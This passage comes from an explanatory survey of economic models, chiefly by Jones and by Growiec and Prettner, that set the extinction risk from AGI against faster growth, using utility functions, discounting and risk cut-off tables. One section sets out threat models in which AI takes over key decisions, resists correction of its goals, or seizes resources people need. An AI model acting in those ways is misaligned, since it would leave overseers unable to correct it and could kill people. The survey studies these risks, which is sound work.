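# Economic models of extinction risk from AGI against unlimited prosperity and space settlement

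## What do these models compare, and in what units?

A small group of economists and philosophers has used formal models to weigh the possible benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the risk of human extinction. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. It could make people many times richer, lengthen their lives and let them settle space, but it could also kill everyone. The models treat this as a gamble and calculate how high the chance of extinction must be before a careful decision-maker would refuse it.

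The papers use different terms for advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use "transformative AI" to mean machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability. He defines neither precisely because his argument does not depend on the difference. Most of the arithmetic does not depend on it either, so "AGI" can stand for all three terms.

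The good outcome is called "cornucopia". Its pairing with extinction comes from the title of a Polish research grant at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, *Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?*, which funded Growiec and Prettner's work. The grant's summary describes cornucopia as "almost unlimited prosperity and the prospect of conquering space". Growiec and Prettner's later equations leave out space and define cornucopia more narrowly, as full automation, very fast growth in consumption, no extinction, and an AI whose goals match human flourishing and stay that way.

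P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. An estimate means little unless it specifies the time period and whether it is conditional on AGI arriving. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, has a p(doom) of 5% for the century and 10% conditional on AGI. The models need the conditional probability because they evaluate decisions about building AGI.

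The simplest models compare two options, building AGI or not building it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones compares a world with AGI, which grows fast if it survives, with a world that keeps growing at about 2% a year and faces no extinction risk. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), observe that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe in this way. Bostrom rejects that baseline because about 170,000 people die every day and other dangerous technologies are on their way. The choice is usually compared to Russian roulette, where a person loses nothing by declining to play, but Bostrom likens humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. He also adds a third option, building AGI later, once it is safer.

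### Why the growth and the danger come together

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. Jones supposes that AGI might raise the rate to 10%, which would double it every seven years. Growiec and Prettner consider 20–30% plausible, and at 30% an economy doubles in under three years. The case for such fast growth rests on the fact that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more human brains.

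In Growiec and Prettner's model, output depends on hardware, which is everything that does physical work, and software, which is the instructions that direct it. People and computers both supply instructions. As long as some mental tasks need a person, there are too few people to direct extra machines, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. Long-run growth then has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive, and they put its pace at 1.75% a year.

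Once computers can do all the mental tasks, that limit disappears. Doubling the number of machines, including computers, then doubles both hardware and software, so output doubles too. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $50 of goods a year, $30 of that is spent on new machines, and $10 worth of old machines wears out. The stock of machines and output both grow by 20% a year, and under these assumptions the rate stays constant. Growiec and Prettner tie the actual rate to the historical pace of Moore's Law, the long-run trend in computing hardware.

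In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model AI workers in research as well as production. More output then pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. In the standard models of research-led growth, this loop makes the growth rate rise over time.

All this assumes that there are no other bottlenecks. Growiec and Prettner say they take energy and other complements to computing to be plentiful. Economists who expect automation to stay partial get far smaller numbers. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts Daron Acemoglu's estimates into about 0.12% a year.

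Jones argues that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same world where it is powerful enough to transform living standards, so the prospects of extinction and prosperity are correlated. Growiec and Prettner explain the link through automation. Running firms, governments and armies is also work, and if people keep doing it, they become the bottleneck. Competitors who hand these decisions to machines will outpace those who don't. Full automation therefore implies an AI takeover of the main decisions, after which human survival depends on the AI's goals. Even without being hostile, an AI with other goals would want the same energy and materials that people need. In their framework, a world without a takeover has neither extinction risk from AI nor a growth explosion.

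That last step is the most open to dispute because it assumes that human supervision would severely slow growth. If people could oversee an economy growing at 10% a year, much of the gain may be available without the takeover. Jones assumes only that power and danger tend to go together. Either way, the models include no option to get the prosperity without the risk.

### Putting money and death on one scale

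The models compare higher consumption with a chance of death by measuring both in flow utility, the welfare that a person gets from one year of life at a given level of consumption. For each option, an imaginary decision-maker called the social planner adds up flow utility over people and years in each possible future, then weights each future's total by its probability. The sum of these weighted totals is the option's expected utility, and the planner picks the option with the highest.

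Say that the future without AGI is worth 100 units, cornucopia 125 and extinction zero. At a 10% risk, building AGI yields 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, and the planner goes ahead. At 20% it yields exactly 100, and the planner is indifferent. That 20% is the risk cut-off, written δ*:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AGI ÷ welfare in the good outcome with AGI)

Everything then depends on how much better the good outcome is. Jones uses the workhorse of macroeconomics, the utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

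u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant, and γ (gamma), the coefficient of risk aversion, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner, who write it as θ, try values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most empirical estimates.

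Utility is unbounded if γ is 1 or below, meaning that enough consumption will raise it past any level. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Utility is then bounded, and infinite wealth is worth only a finite amount.

The constant ū matters a great deal when one of the options is death. In most of economics it doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every year's utility changes no decision about saving or spending so long as everyone stays alive whatever happens. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. That number is arbitrary, but the gap between it and the utility of an ordinary year of life is not. Suppose γ = 2, today's consumption is 1, and a planner can either keep today's consumption for ever or accept some risk of extinction for a chance at unlimited consumption for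 ever. If ū is 2, life today is worth 1 and the best possible life is worth 2, so the planner will accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. If ū is 101, the cut-off is about 1%. If ū is zero, life today is worth −1 and extinction counts as an improvement.

So something from outside has to settle how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones takes it from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum that people or regulators will pay to remove small risks of death, per death avoided. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, explains the idea with a 1-in-1,000 risk: the implied VSL is 1,000 times what people will pay to be rid of it. A person who would pay $10,000 has a VSL of $10 million, which is roughly the American figure that Jones uses. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live,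 it comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption, and this ratio is the value of a life-year, v:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) ≈ 6

The term u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, and dividing by it converts welfare into money. The ratio exceeds 1 because the last dollars a person spends in a year add far less welfare than the first, which pay for food and shelter.

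Jones picks ū separately for each γ so that v is 6 today. On that footing a year of life has the following flow utility:

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.000 | 6.000 | 6.000 |
| 2 | 6.693 | 6.500 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.303 | 6.900 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.605 | 6.990 | 6.500 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the welfare that further consumption could ever add. Unlimited wealth raises welfare from 6 to 7, so a planner who compares it with consumption held at today's level would refuse any extinction risk above one in seven. Jones's cut-offs for this case are lower because his world without AGI also keeps getting richer. Richer people also value life more relative to consumption. With γ = 2, a person who consumes twice today's average values a year of life at 13 years'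 consumption, compared with about 6.7 with γ = 1.

One weakness is that the evidence on the VSL comes from small risks. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that consistent theories of choice keep the value of a life constant only for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. Jones uses the VSL to fix one point on the curve and uses the formula to get the rest, rather than multiplying the VSL by a large probability. His answer for a 10% risk and a hundredfold gain therefore depends on the shape of the formula, since no one has observed people making that choice.

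Growiec and Prettner set the scale without using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Their utility formula is (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ), where c is consumption and c = 1 is bare subsistence. Utility at subsistence is zero, the same as being dead, so the value of an ordinary life depends on how far above subsistence people already are.

### Adding up over time

The models also have to sum welfare over years, some of them very distant. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight. A year of life a century from now counts for 37% of a year today at a discount rate of 1%, and for less than 1% of a year today at a rate of 5%. Leigh points out that at 5% one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now, which few people would accept. Growiec and Prettner run their model with rates from 0.2% to 5%.

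Risk accumulates over time as well. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant δ, the probability of surviving T years is

S(T) = exp(−δT)

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten years and about an even chance of surviving seventy. Risk that builds up for as long as a situation lasts is called state risk. Transition risk comes all at once, with the move to a new situation, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Jones uses δ for a yearly hazard in his first model and for a one-time probability in his second, so the two are easy to confuse. A δ of 2% is a small risk if taken once but a grave one if repeated every year.

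Finally, the planner needs a rule about whose welfare to add. Total utilitarianism adds the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so extra happy people make the world better. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever the planner decides. Population size cancels out in Jones's simplest model because the same people stand to gain and to lose. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a person-affecting view and mostly measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, so it doesn't need a consumption scale.

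### Where the models come from

The earliest of these arguments did not use a growth model. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes and, as Parson recounts, priced extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to include the lives that would never follow, and valued each life at only $50,000. Posner also worried about machines with more than human intelligence, in passages collected in MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, but did not price that risk. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) added life and death to growth theory and found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a rich society may prefer safety to growth. Aschenbrenner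 (2020) extended this to extinction in *Existential risk and growth* and suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Jones's paper on AI followed in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2024. Growiec and Prettner's paper came in 2025. In their April 2026 revision, the danger can appear long after the AI has taken over, whereas in Jones's model it strikes once. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 but left out future generations, which reversed the emphasis of his 2003 argument.

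## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Jones built two models of this question in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the running-time model, the planner runs a dangerous AI for a chosen number of years to speed up growth, then shuts it down. In the one-time gamble, the planner either adopts the AI permanently, facing the whole extinction risk on adoption, or never adopts it. The results in this section assume that AI leaves ordinary death rates unchanged. If AI also halved them, Jones's planner would accept an extinction risk of about one in four even with γ = 3.

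### How long to run a dangerous AI

While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g and everyone faces a yearly extinction risk of δ. If the planner runs it for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to

c = c₀ × exp(gT)

and humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). Jones simplifies by making everything happen at once. The planner picks T, the growth and the risk arrive immediately, and the survivors consume c every year for ever. N people who each get u(c) a year for ever, discounted at rate ρ, have a total welfare of N × u(c) / ρ. Expected welfare is therefore

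EU = exp(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

Running the AI for longer raises consumption but lowers the chance that anyone is around to enjoy it. To find the balance, differentiate EU with respect to T. Both effects carry the factor exp(−δT) × N / ρ, and without it the derivative is

g × c × u′(c) − δ × u(c)

The planner keeps going while this is positive and stops at the consumption level c* where it reaches zero. Setting it to zero and dividing by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's stopping rule:

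v(c*) = g / δ

Here v is the value of a life-year in multiples of a year's consumption, as before. Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio.

Suppose the AI adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Today a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of losing every future year is as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. The 10% gain is larger than that loss, so the planner uses the AI. But as people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth, and the planner shuts the AI down.

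Population (N) drops out of the rule because the same people stand to gain and to lose, and the discount rate (ρ) drops out because both the gain and the loss last for ever. Markus' Academy (2025), in its summary of a lecture Jones gave in May 2023, explains that the planner uses AI until the value of the extra lives lost exceeds the gain from growth. Caring more about the distant future makes no difference, but only because Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk come in the first moment.

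The rule also works only if v rises with consumption, which it does when γ is 1 or more. With γ = 0.5, v would fall from 6 towards 2 as people got richer. The planner would then never want to stop, and the probability of extinction would approach 1.

### Forty years, or none

With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set at 1, the value of a life-year is v(c) = 6 + log c. If growth g is 10% a year and extinction risk δ is 1% a year, the planner stops when v reaches 10. Log c is then 4, so consumption has risen by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

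To illustrate the potential gain from faster growth, Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Markus' Academy equates a 55-fold rise with roughly the growth of the last 2,000 years.

With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by only 57%. With γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5, and the planner stops after 2.4 years. The table gives Jones's results for yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and results calculated from his formula for 0.5%.

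| Yearly risk (δ) | γ | Years of running | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 11 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3% |
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The ratio g/δ is 5 and a year of life is worth 6, so the expected loss from even the first year of growth exceeds the gain. The decision switches at a risk of 1.67%, where g/δ equals 6. Jones stresses how abrupt this switch is, since nobody knows the yearly risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%. He calls both values "completely made up".

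The result at 2% is also sensitive to the value of a life-year. Jones's v of 6 assumes consumption of about $40,000 per person. His later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower v to about 4.5 if a year of life is still worth $250,000. The planner with log utility would then run the 2% AI for about five years, and the 1% AI for 55 years with a total extinction risk of 42%.

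The log case has a stranger feature. Its stopping rule can be rearranged to give the accumulated risk directly:

δT = 1 − 6δ/g

As the yearly risk falls, the right-hand side rises towards 1, and the total probability of extinction rises towards 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. This planner therefore takes more total risk with a safer AI, because the planner runs it for much longer. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the total probability of extinction never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

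These totals are the risks the planner would choose when free to stop at any time, which differ from the maximum risk the planner would accept. In the log case, a 55-fold rise in consumption increases flow utility from 6 to 10. The planner would accept any risk up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%, if that rise were offered as a single take-it-or-leave-it bet.

### A risk taken once

For the one-time gamble, Jones calculates δ*, the extinction risk below which adopting the AI is better than never having it. The planner doesn't need to know the yearly risk. Consumption now grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% a year with it. Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

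The planner adds up the flow utility of everyone alive at each date. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, which gives later years more weight because they contain more people, while the discount rate ρ gives them less. The combined effect is an effective discount rate:

r = ρ − b + m

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so r is 2%. With γ above 1, and with today's population and consumption both set at 1, total welfare when consumption grows at rate g is

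U(g) = ū/r − [1/(γ − 1)] × 1/(r + (γ − 1)g)

The first term, ū/r, is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling of utility from today. The second is the shortfall, the welfare lost because people start below the ceiling and take time to approach it. Growth can shrink the shortfall but does not change the first term.

With γ = 2 the ceiling ū is 7, and the arithmetic is short. Life at the ceiling for ever is worth 7/0.02 = 350. At 2% growth the shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, which leaves 325. At 10% growth it is 1/0.12 = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. With infinite consumption there is no shortfall, and the total is the full 350. The cut-offs are

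1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth

1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for infinite consumption

Jones reports these and the values for γ = 1.01 and γ = 3. The row for 1.5 comes from the same formula.

| γ | Ceiling on flow utility (today = 6) | Cut-off with 10% growth | Cut-off with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

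*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), gives γ = 1.5 as roughly what studies measure, so the value is worth including. The cut-offs for γ = 1.5 are more than double those for γ = 2.

### Why infinite consumption buys so little

For a singularity, Jones reduces the cut-off to the product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g₀ and r at 2%, this becomes

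δ* = 1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1) = 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 ≈ 7.1%

If consumption otherwise stayed at today's level, the cut-off for extinction risk would be one-seventh, because infinite wealth adds only the last seventh of the best possible life. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also move people towards that life, and after discounting it would deliver half of the missing welfare without any AI. The planner is therefore risking everything to gain one-fourteenth of the best possible future.

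In the formula, a higher value of life, greater curvature and faster ordinary growth all lower the cut-off. A higher discount rate raises it, because a planner who discounts heavily places little value on wealth that ordinary growth will bring in a century, and so gains more from getting it immediately. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cut-off.

With γ = 2, moving from 2% to 10% growth raises total welfare by 16.7 units, two-thirds of the 25 that a singularity with infinite consumption would add. Jones went a little further in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is badly wrong with γ = 1.01, when 10% growth provides less than 4% of the gain.

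If γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility. Even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite utility has infinite expected value, so the planner accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics focuses on γ above 1.

But even with γ = 1 ruled out, the planner may accept a large risk. At γ = 1.01 utility has a ceiling, but it is almost 18 times as high as today's utility, so the planner accepts a 93% risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite Jones when they say that only unbounded utility overturns their own cautious result, but in Jones's model a high enough ceiling has nearly the same effect. The planner is cautious at γ = 2 because of the assumption that Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could provide.

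That assumption comes from the calibration and can be challenged. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden credits Philip Trammell with the worry that new products may keep raising the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 with γ = 2, and the world without AI kept the old ceiling, the singularity would be worth 8/0.02 = 400 and the cut-off would rise from 7% to 19%. If AI invents most new products, this gap in the model seems more serious than the exact value of γ.

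### The draft and the published version

The figures above come from Jones's November 2023 draft. Jones revised the draft in April 2024, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, later that year. The one-time gamble also changed. In the revised version that Houlden summarises, the planner discounts the welfare of people born later at a social rate, while individuals discount their own later years at a separate rate. This lets a government give future generations nearly full weight and still respect people's impatience about their own lives.

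The numbers also seem to have changed. In his slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones summarizes the published findings as a 33% risk with log utility and "2% or less" with γ = 2 or 3. The draft's 4.9% for γ = 2 doesn't fit that summary. In the May 2024 article, Jones gave 4% as the accepted risk before any improvement in mortality.

Giving the future more weight would push the cut-off in this direction. In the draft's formula, cutting the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.5% lowers the γ = 2 cut-off for 10% growth from 4.9% to 2.2%. But the same change would raise the cut-off for log utility well above 33%, so a lower rate can't be the whole explanation. The 33% matches the running-time model, which suggests the slides combine results from both models. The 4.9% is best quoted as a draft figure. The contrast between log utility and γ = 2 or more is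 the same in every version.

### What happens when others change the assumptions

In the running-time model, the economy grows only while the AI is on. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year after the AI shuts down and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With γ = 1.01, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another of his cases, the planner no longer turns the AI on.

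With log utility, the stopping rule under Houlden's assumptions becomes

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

The benefit of AI includes only the growth it adds, which is eight percentage points instead of ten. Extinction is also a greater loss, because it destroys a future that would have kept getting richer, and the last term measures this difference. At a discount rate of 5%, the planner stops when v reaches 7.6, after 16 years and a total risk of about 15%. At 2%, the planner stops after ten years. At 1%, the right-hand side is exactly 6, today's value of a life-year, so the planner never starts.

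The discount rate does matter, then, and the one-in-three risk in the running-time model depends on treating AI as the only source of growth. The one-time gamble already allows for ordinary growth and still gives an acceptable risk of 35% near log utility. In that model, AI delivers 10% growth forever after a single risk, whereas in the running-time model each extra year of AI growth adds more risk. The correction for ordinary growth is smaller when AI growth is faster. With AI growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 5%, the planner with log utility stops when v reaches 27.6, compared with 30 in Jones's original model.

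Houlden then adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the planner discounts little or the pause achieves the larger cut. The biggest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety, with losses of around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on local optima. The corrected results include optimal pauses that his original table had missed.

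Population growth pushes the other way. If the AI makes the population grow at rate n while it runs, Houlden's version of the stopping rule is

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

Extra people directly offset expected deaths, because a total utilitarian counts both in lives. With 10% economic growth, a 2% yearly risk and 1% population growth, the planner behaves as if the risk were 1% and, with log utility, runs the AI for 40 years, whereas Jones's planner would not start it. If population growth (n) is as large as the yearly risk (δ), the planner never has a reason to stop.

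Harsimony makes a similar change to the one-time gamble. In a case where AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off is 30%. It rises to 52% if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year as well. With still faster population growth, the formula gives acceptable risks above 100%, because population then grows faster than the planner discounts the future. Total welfare is infinite in that case, so the formula no longer applies.

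To limit this effect, harsimony makes extra people count for less as the population grows. If welfare depends on the logarithm of population, the cut-off is 36%, but that number deserves little weight because it depends on whether people are counted singly or in billions. Harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, on the ground that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. The constant does matter here, for the same reason that ū does, because extinction is also worth zero. A more sharply curved function with today's actual population gives a cut-off of 8%. Today's population is already so close to that function's ceiling that further growth barely affects the result.

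### What Jones leaves out

Jones says he isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down, and he sets aside how anyone could do so. He cautions, according to the May 2024 article, that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He estimates that reaching that rate through research would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

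The omissions Jones lists include spending on safety, which could lower the risk before the planner has to decide, and delay. It may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and Jones says calculations like his apply only then. So if the real risk is 3% and the cut-off is 4.9%, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but adopting it in ten years at a risk of 1% could be better still.

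Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction much worse, and that a planner who agreed with them would have lower cut-offs.

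## Why do similar models accept such different levels of risk?

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with the same γ and the prospect of 30% growth, refuses any risk above about one in 87,000. The models have similar structures, and nearly all of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how much better ordinary life is than death. Changing that assumption brings the results within a few percentage points of each other.

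### Four conditions and five ways to fail

Growiec and Prettner start from a decision tree with four uncertain steps. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it:

- p₁: AGI arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂: It takes over the main decisions.
- p₃: Its goals at takeover are misaligned with long-run human flourishing.
- p₄: Its goals are aligned at takeover, but nobody can correct them later.

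There are two routes to doom, one through AI that is misaligned from the start and one through AI that starts out aligned but can't be corrected:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The last step concerns whether the AI is "corrigible", meaning that it revises its goals when new facts show they were wrong, and that its goals stay sound when it improves itself. Growiec and Prettner expect that AI will not be corrigible by default, because changing its goals would make its current ones harder to achieve.

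If AGI arrives but doesn't take over, growth is somewhat faster than without AGI. Cornucopia requires a takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible. In the seminar slides *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) gives the probability of cornucopia as p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

Similar values of p(doom) can therefore accompany very different chances of cornucopia. If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19% and the chance of cornucopia is 6%. If AGI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of failing at each of the last two steps, p(doom) is 15% and the chance of cornucopia is 65%. The paper gives both sets of numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

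After a takeover, Growiec and Prettner see five ways to fail:

1. The AI cares nothing for people and takes the energy and materials they need.
2. It pursues too narrow a measure of human welfare and neglects needs that the measure leaves out.
3. It pursues too wide a measure, which it can raise without looking after people.
4. Its actions have side effects, such as pollution or a loss of human purpose, that build up until they threaten survival.
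5. It stops working, and people can't run the economy it has built.

The first failure would probably kill everyone soon after the takeover, but the others could take decades or centuries. An AI might improve life for a hundred years before some unnoticed side effect became lethal. The planner therefore has to consider both how likely extinction is and when it might happen.

Even an aligned AI would need a rule for combining people's welfare. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total welfare might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. An AI maximising average welfare might keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. An AI concerned only with the worst-off person would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. They conclude that many people could fare badly even if AI is aligned in principle.

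Their numerical results leave out how the gains would be distributed. A single representative person receives the average gain, although Growiec expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, so wages would no longer be the main way of distributing income. A thousandfold rise in average consumption would be worth much less if most people got little of it.

### What the baseline planner accepts

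In the baseline of the April 2026 version, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% a year without one. Growiec and Prettner call the 30% rate optimistic. The planner decides as follows:

- If extinction is certain, build AGI only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If extinction would be immediate, build AGI only if its probability is below 0.28%.
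- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, and an AI that can't be corrected would cause extinction after 50 years, build AGI only if the chance of getting such an AI is below 1.2%.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, never build AGI.

One passage in the paper gives 0.0028% instead of 0.28%. The table, the list of baseline results and the formula all give 0.28%. The error probably came from adding a percent sign to the decimal 0.0028.

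The first three answers share a cause, which is that cornucopia is worth only about 0.28% more than ordinary growth. A planner who would gain so little can't afford to lose more than 0.28% of the future's value. At a 3% discount rate, the years after year 196 carry a share of

exp(−0.03 × 196) ≈ 0.28%

of the total weight. Losing all of those years for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. The years after year 50 carry 22% of the weight, so a 1.2% chance of losing them costs about the same again.

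All these probabilities are conditional on a takeover, not just on the arrival of AGI.

In February 2026 Growiec was still using γ = 2 as the baseline, which gave cut-offs of about 0.001% for immediate extinction and 379 years for certain extinction. Lowering γ to 1.5 raised the tolerable immediate risk more than 200-fold, whereas the same change only doubles it in Jones's model.

### When patience makes the planner bolder

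Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction but would accept certain extinction only if it came later. The table gives both cut-offs for 30% growth. The figures for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are theirs. Those for γ = 1.5 are calculated from their formulas and match their baseline at a 3% discount rate.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Immediate risk, γ = 1 | Immediate risk, γ = 1.5 | Immediate risk, γ = 2 | Earliest certain extinction, γ = 1 | Earliest certain extinction, γ = 1.5 | Earliest certain extinction, γ = 2 |
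|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% | 30 years | 118 years | 225 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% | 85 years | 613 years | 1,186 years |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 6,551 years |

With γ = 1, the cut-off for immediate extinction simplifies to

δ* = (g_AI − g) / (g_AI + ρ × log c₀)

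where g_AI and g are the growth rates with and without a takeover and c₀ is consumption at the start. A lower discount rate makes the denominator smaller and so raises the cut-off. With log utility, a constant growth rate adds the same amount to flow utility every year, for ever, so the advantage of fast growth keeps widening. A patient planner gives more weight to the distant years in which that advantage is largest.

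Extinction at a later date also eliminates those distant years. The impatient planner in the top row would accept certain extinction 30 years after the takeover in exchange for explosive growth until then, while the patient planner in the bottom row would require 267 years. Without discounting, no finite date would be late enough, because an endless future is worth infinitely more than one that ends.

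With γ = 1.5 or 2, more patient planners mostly tolerate less risk of both kinds of extinction. As in Jones's model, ordinary growth eventually approaches the same ceiling on utility, so a patient planner gains little from reaching it sooner. Growiec and Prettner's claim about immediate extinction therefore holds at γ = 1 but mostly fails at the higher values they consider realistic.

Even at γ = 1, the claim depends on the growth explosion never ending. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the average year in the planner's calculation is 500 years away. By then, 30% growth would have multiplied consumption by about 10⁶⁵, more than the number of atoms in the Solar System. If growth instead falls back to 1.75% after 30 years, when consumption is about 8,000 times higher, the formula gives cut-offs of 28%, 33%, 37% and 30% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. Patience then makes little difference,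 and the cut-off at a 0.2% discount rate is 30% instead of 88%.

The discount rate, ρ, can also account for population growth or other dangers. Growiec and Prettner show that a total utilitarian can subtract the population growth rate from ρ, and that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes can be added to it. Both adjustments work only if AGI doesn't change those rates.

### Risk that rises with consumption

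The fourth failure mode, mounting side effects, needs a yearly risk that changes over time. Growiec and Prettner adapt a formula from Aschenbrenner's work on growth and extinction, but make the risk rise much more slowly with consumption:

m(t) = ε × log C(t)

Here m(t) is the hazard rate in year t, C(t) is consumption in multiples of subsistence, and ε (epsilon) sets how dangerous consumption is. If consumption grows by 30% a year, the hazard rate rises by a small amount, 0.3 × ε, every year. Extinction is eventually certain because the hazard rate never stops rising.

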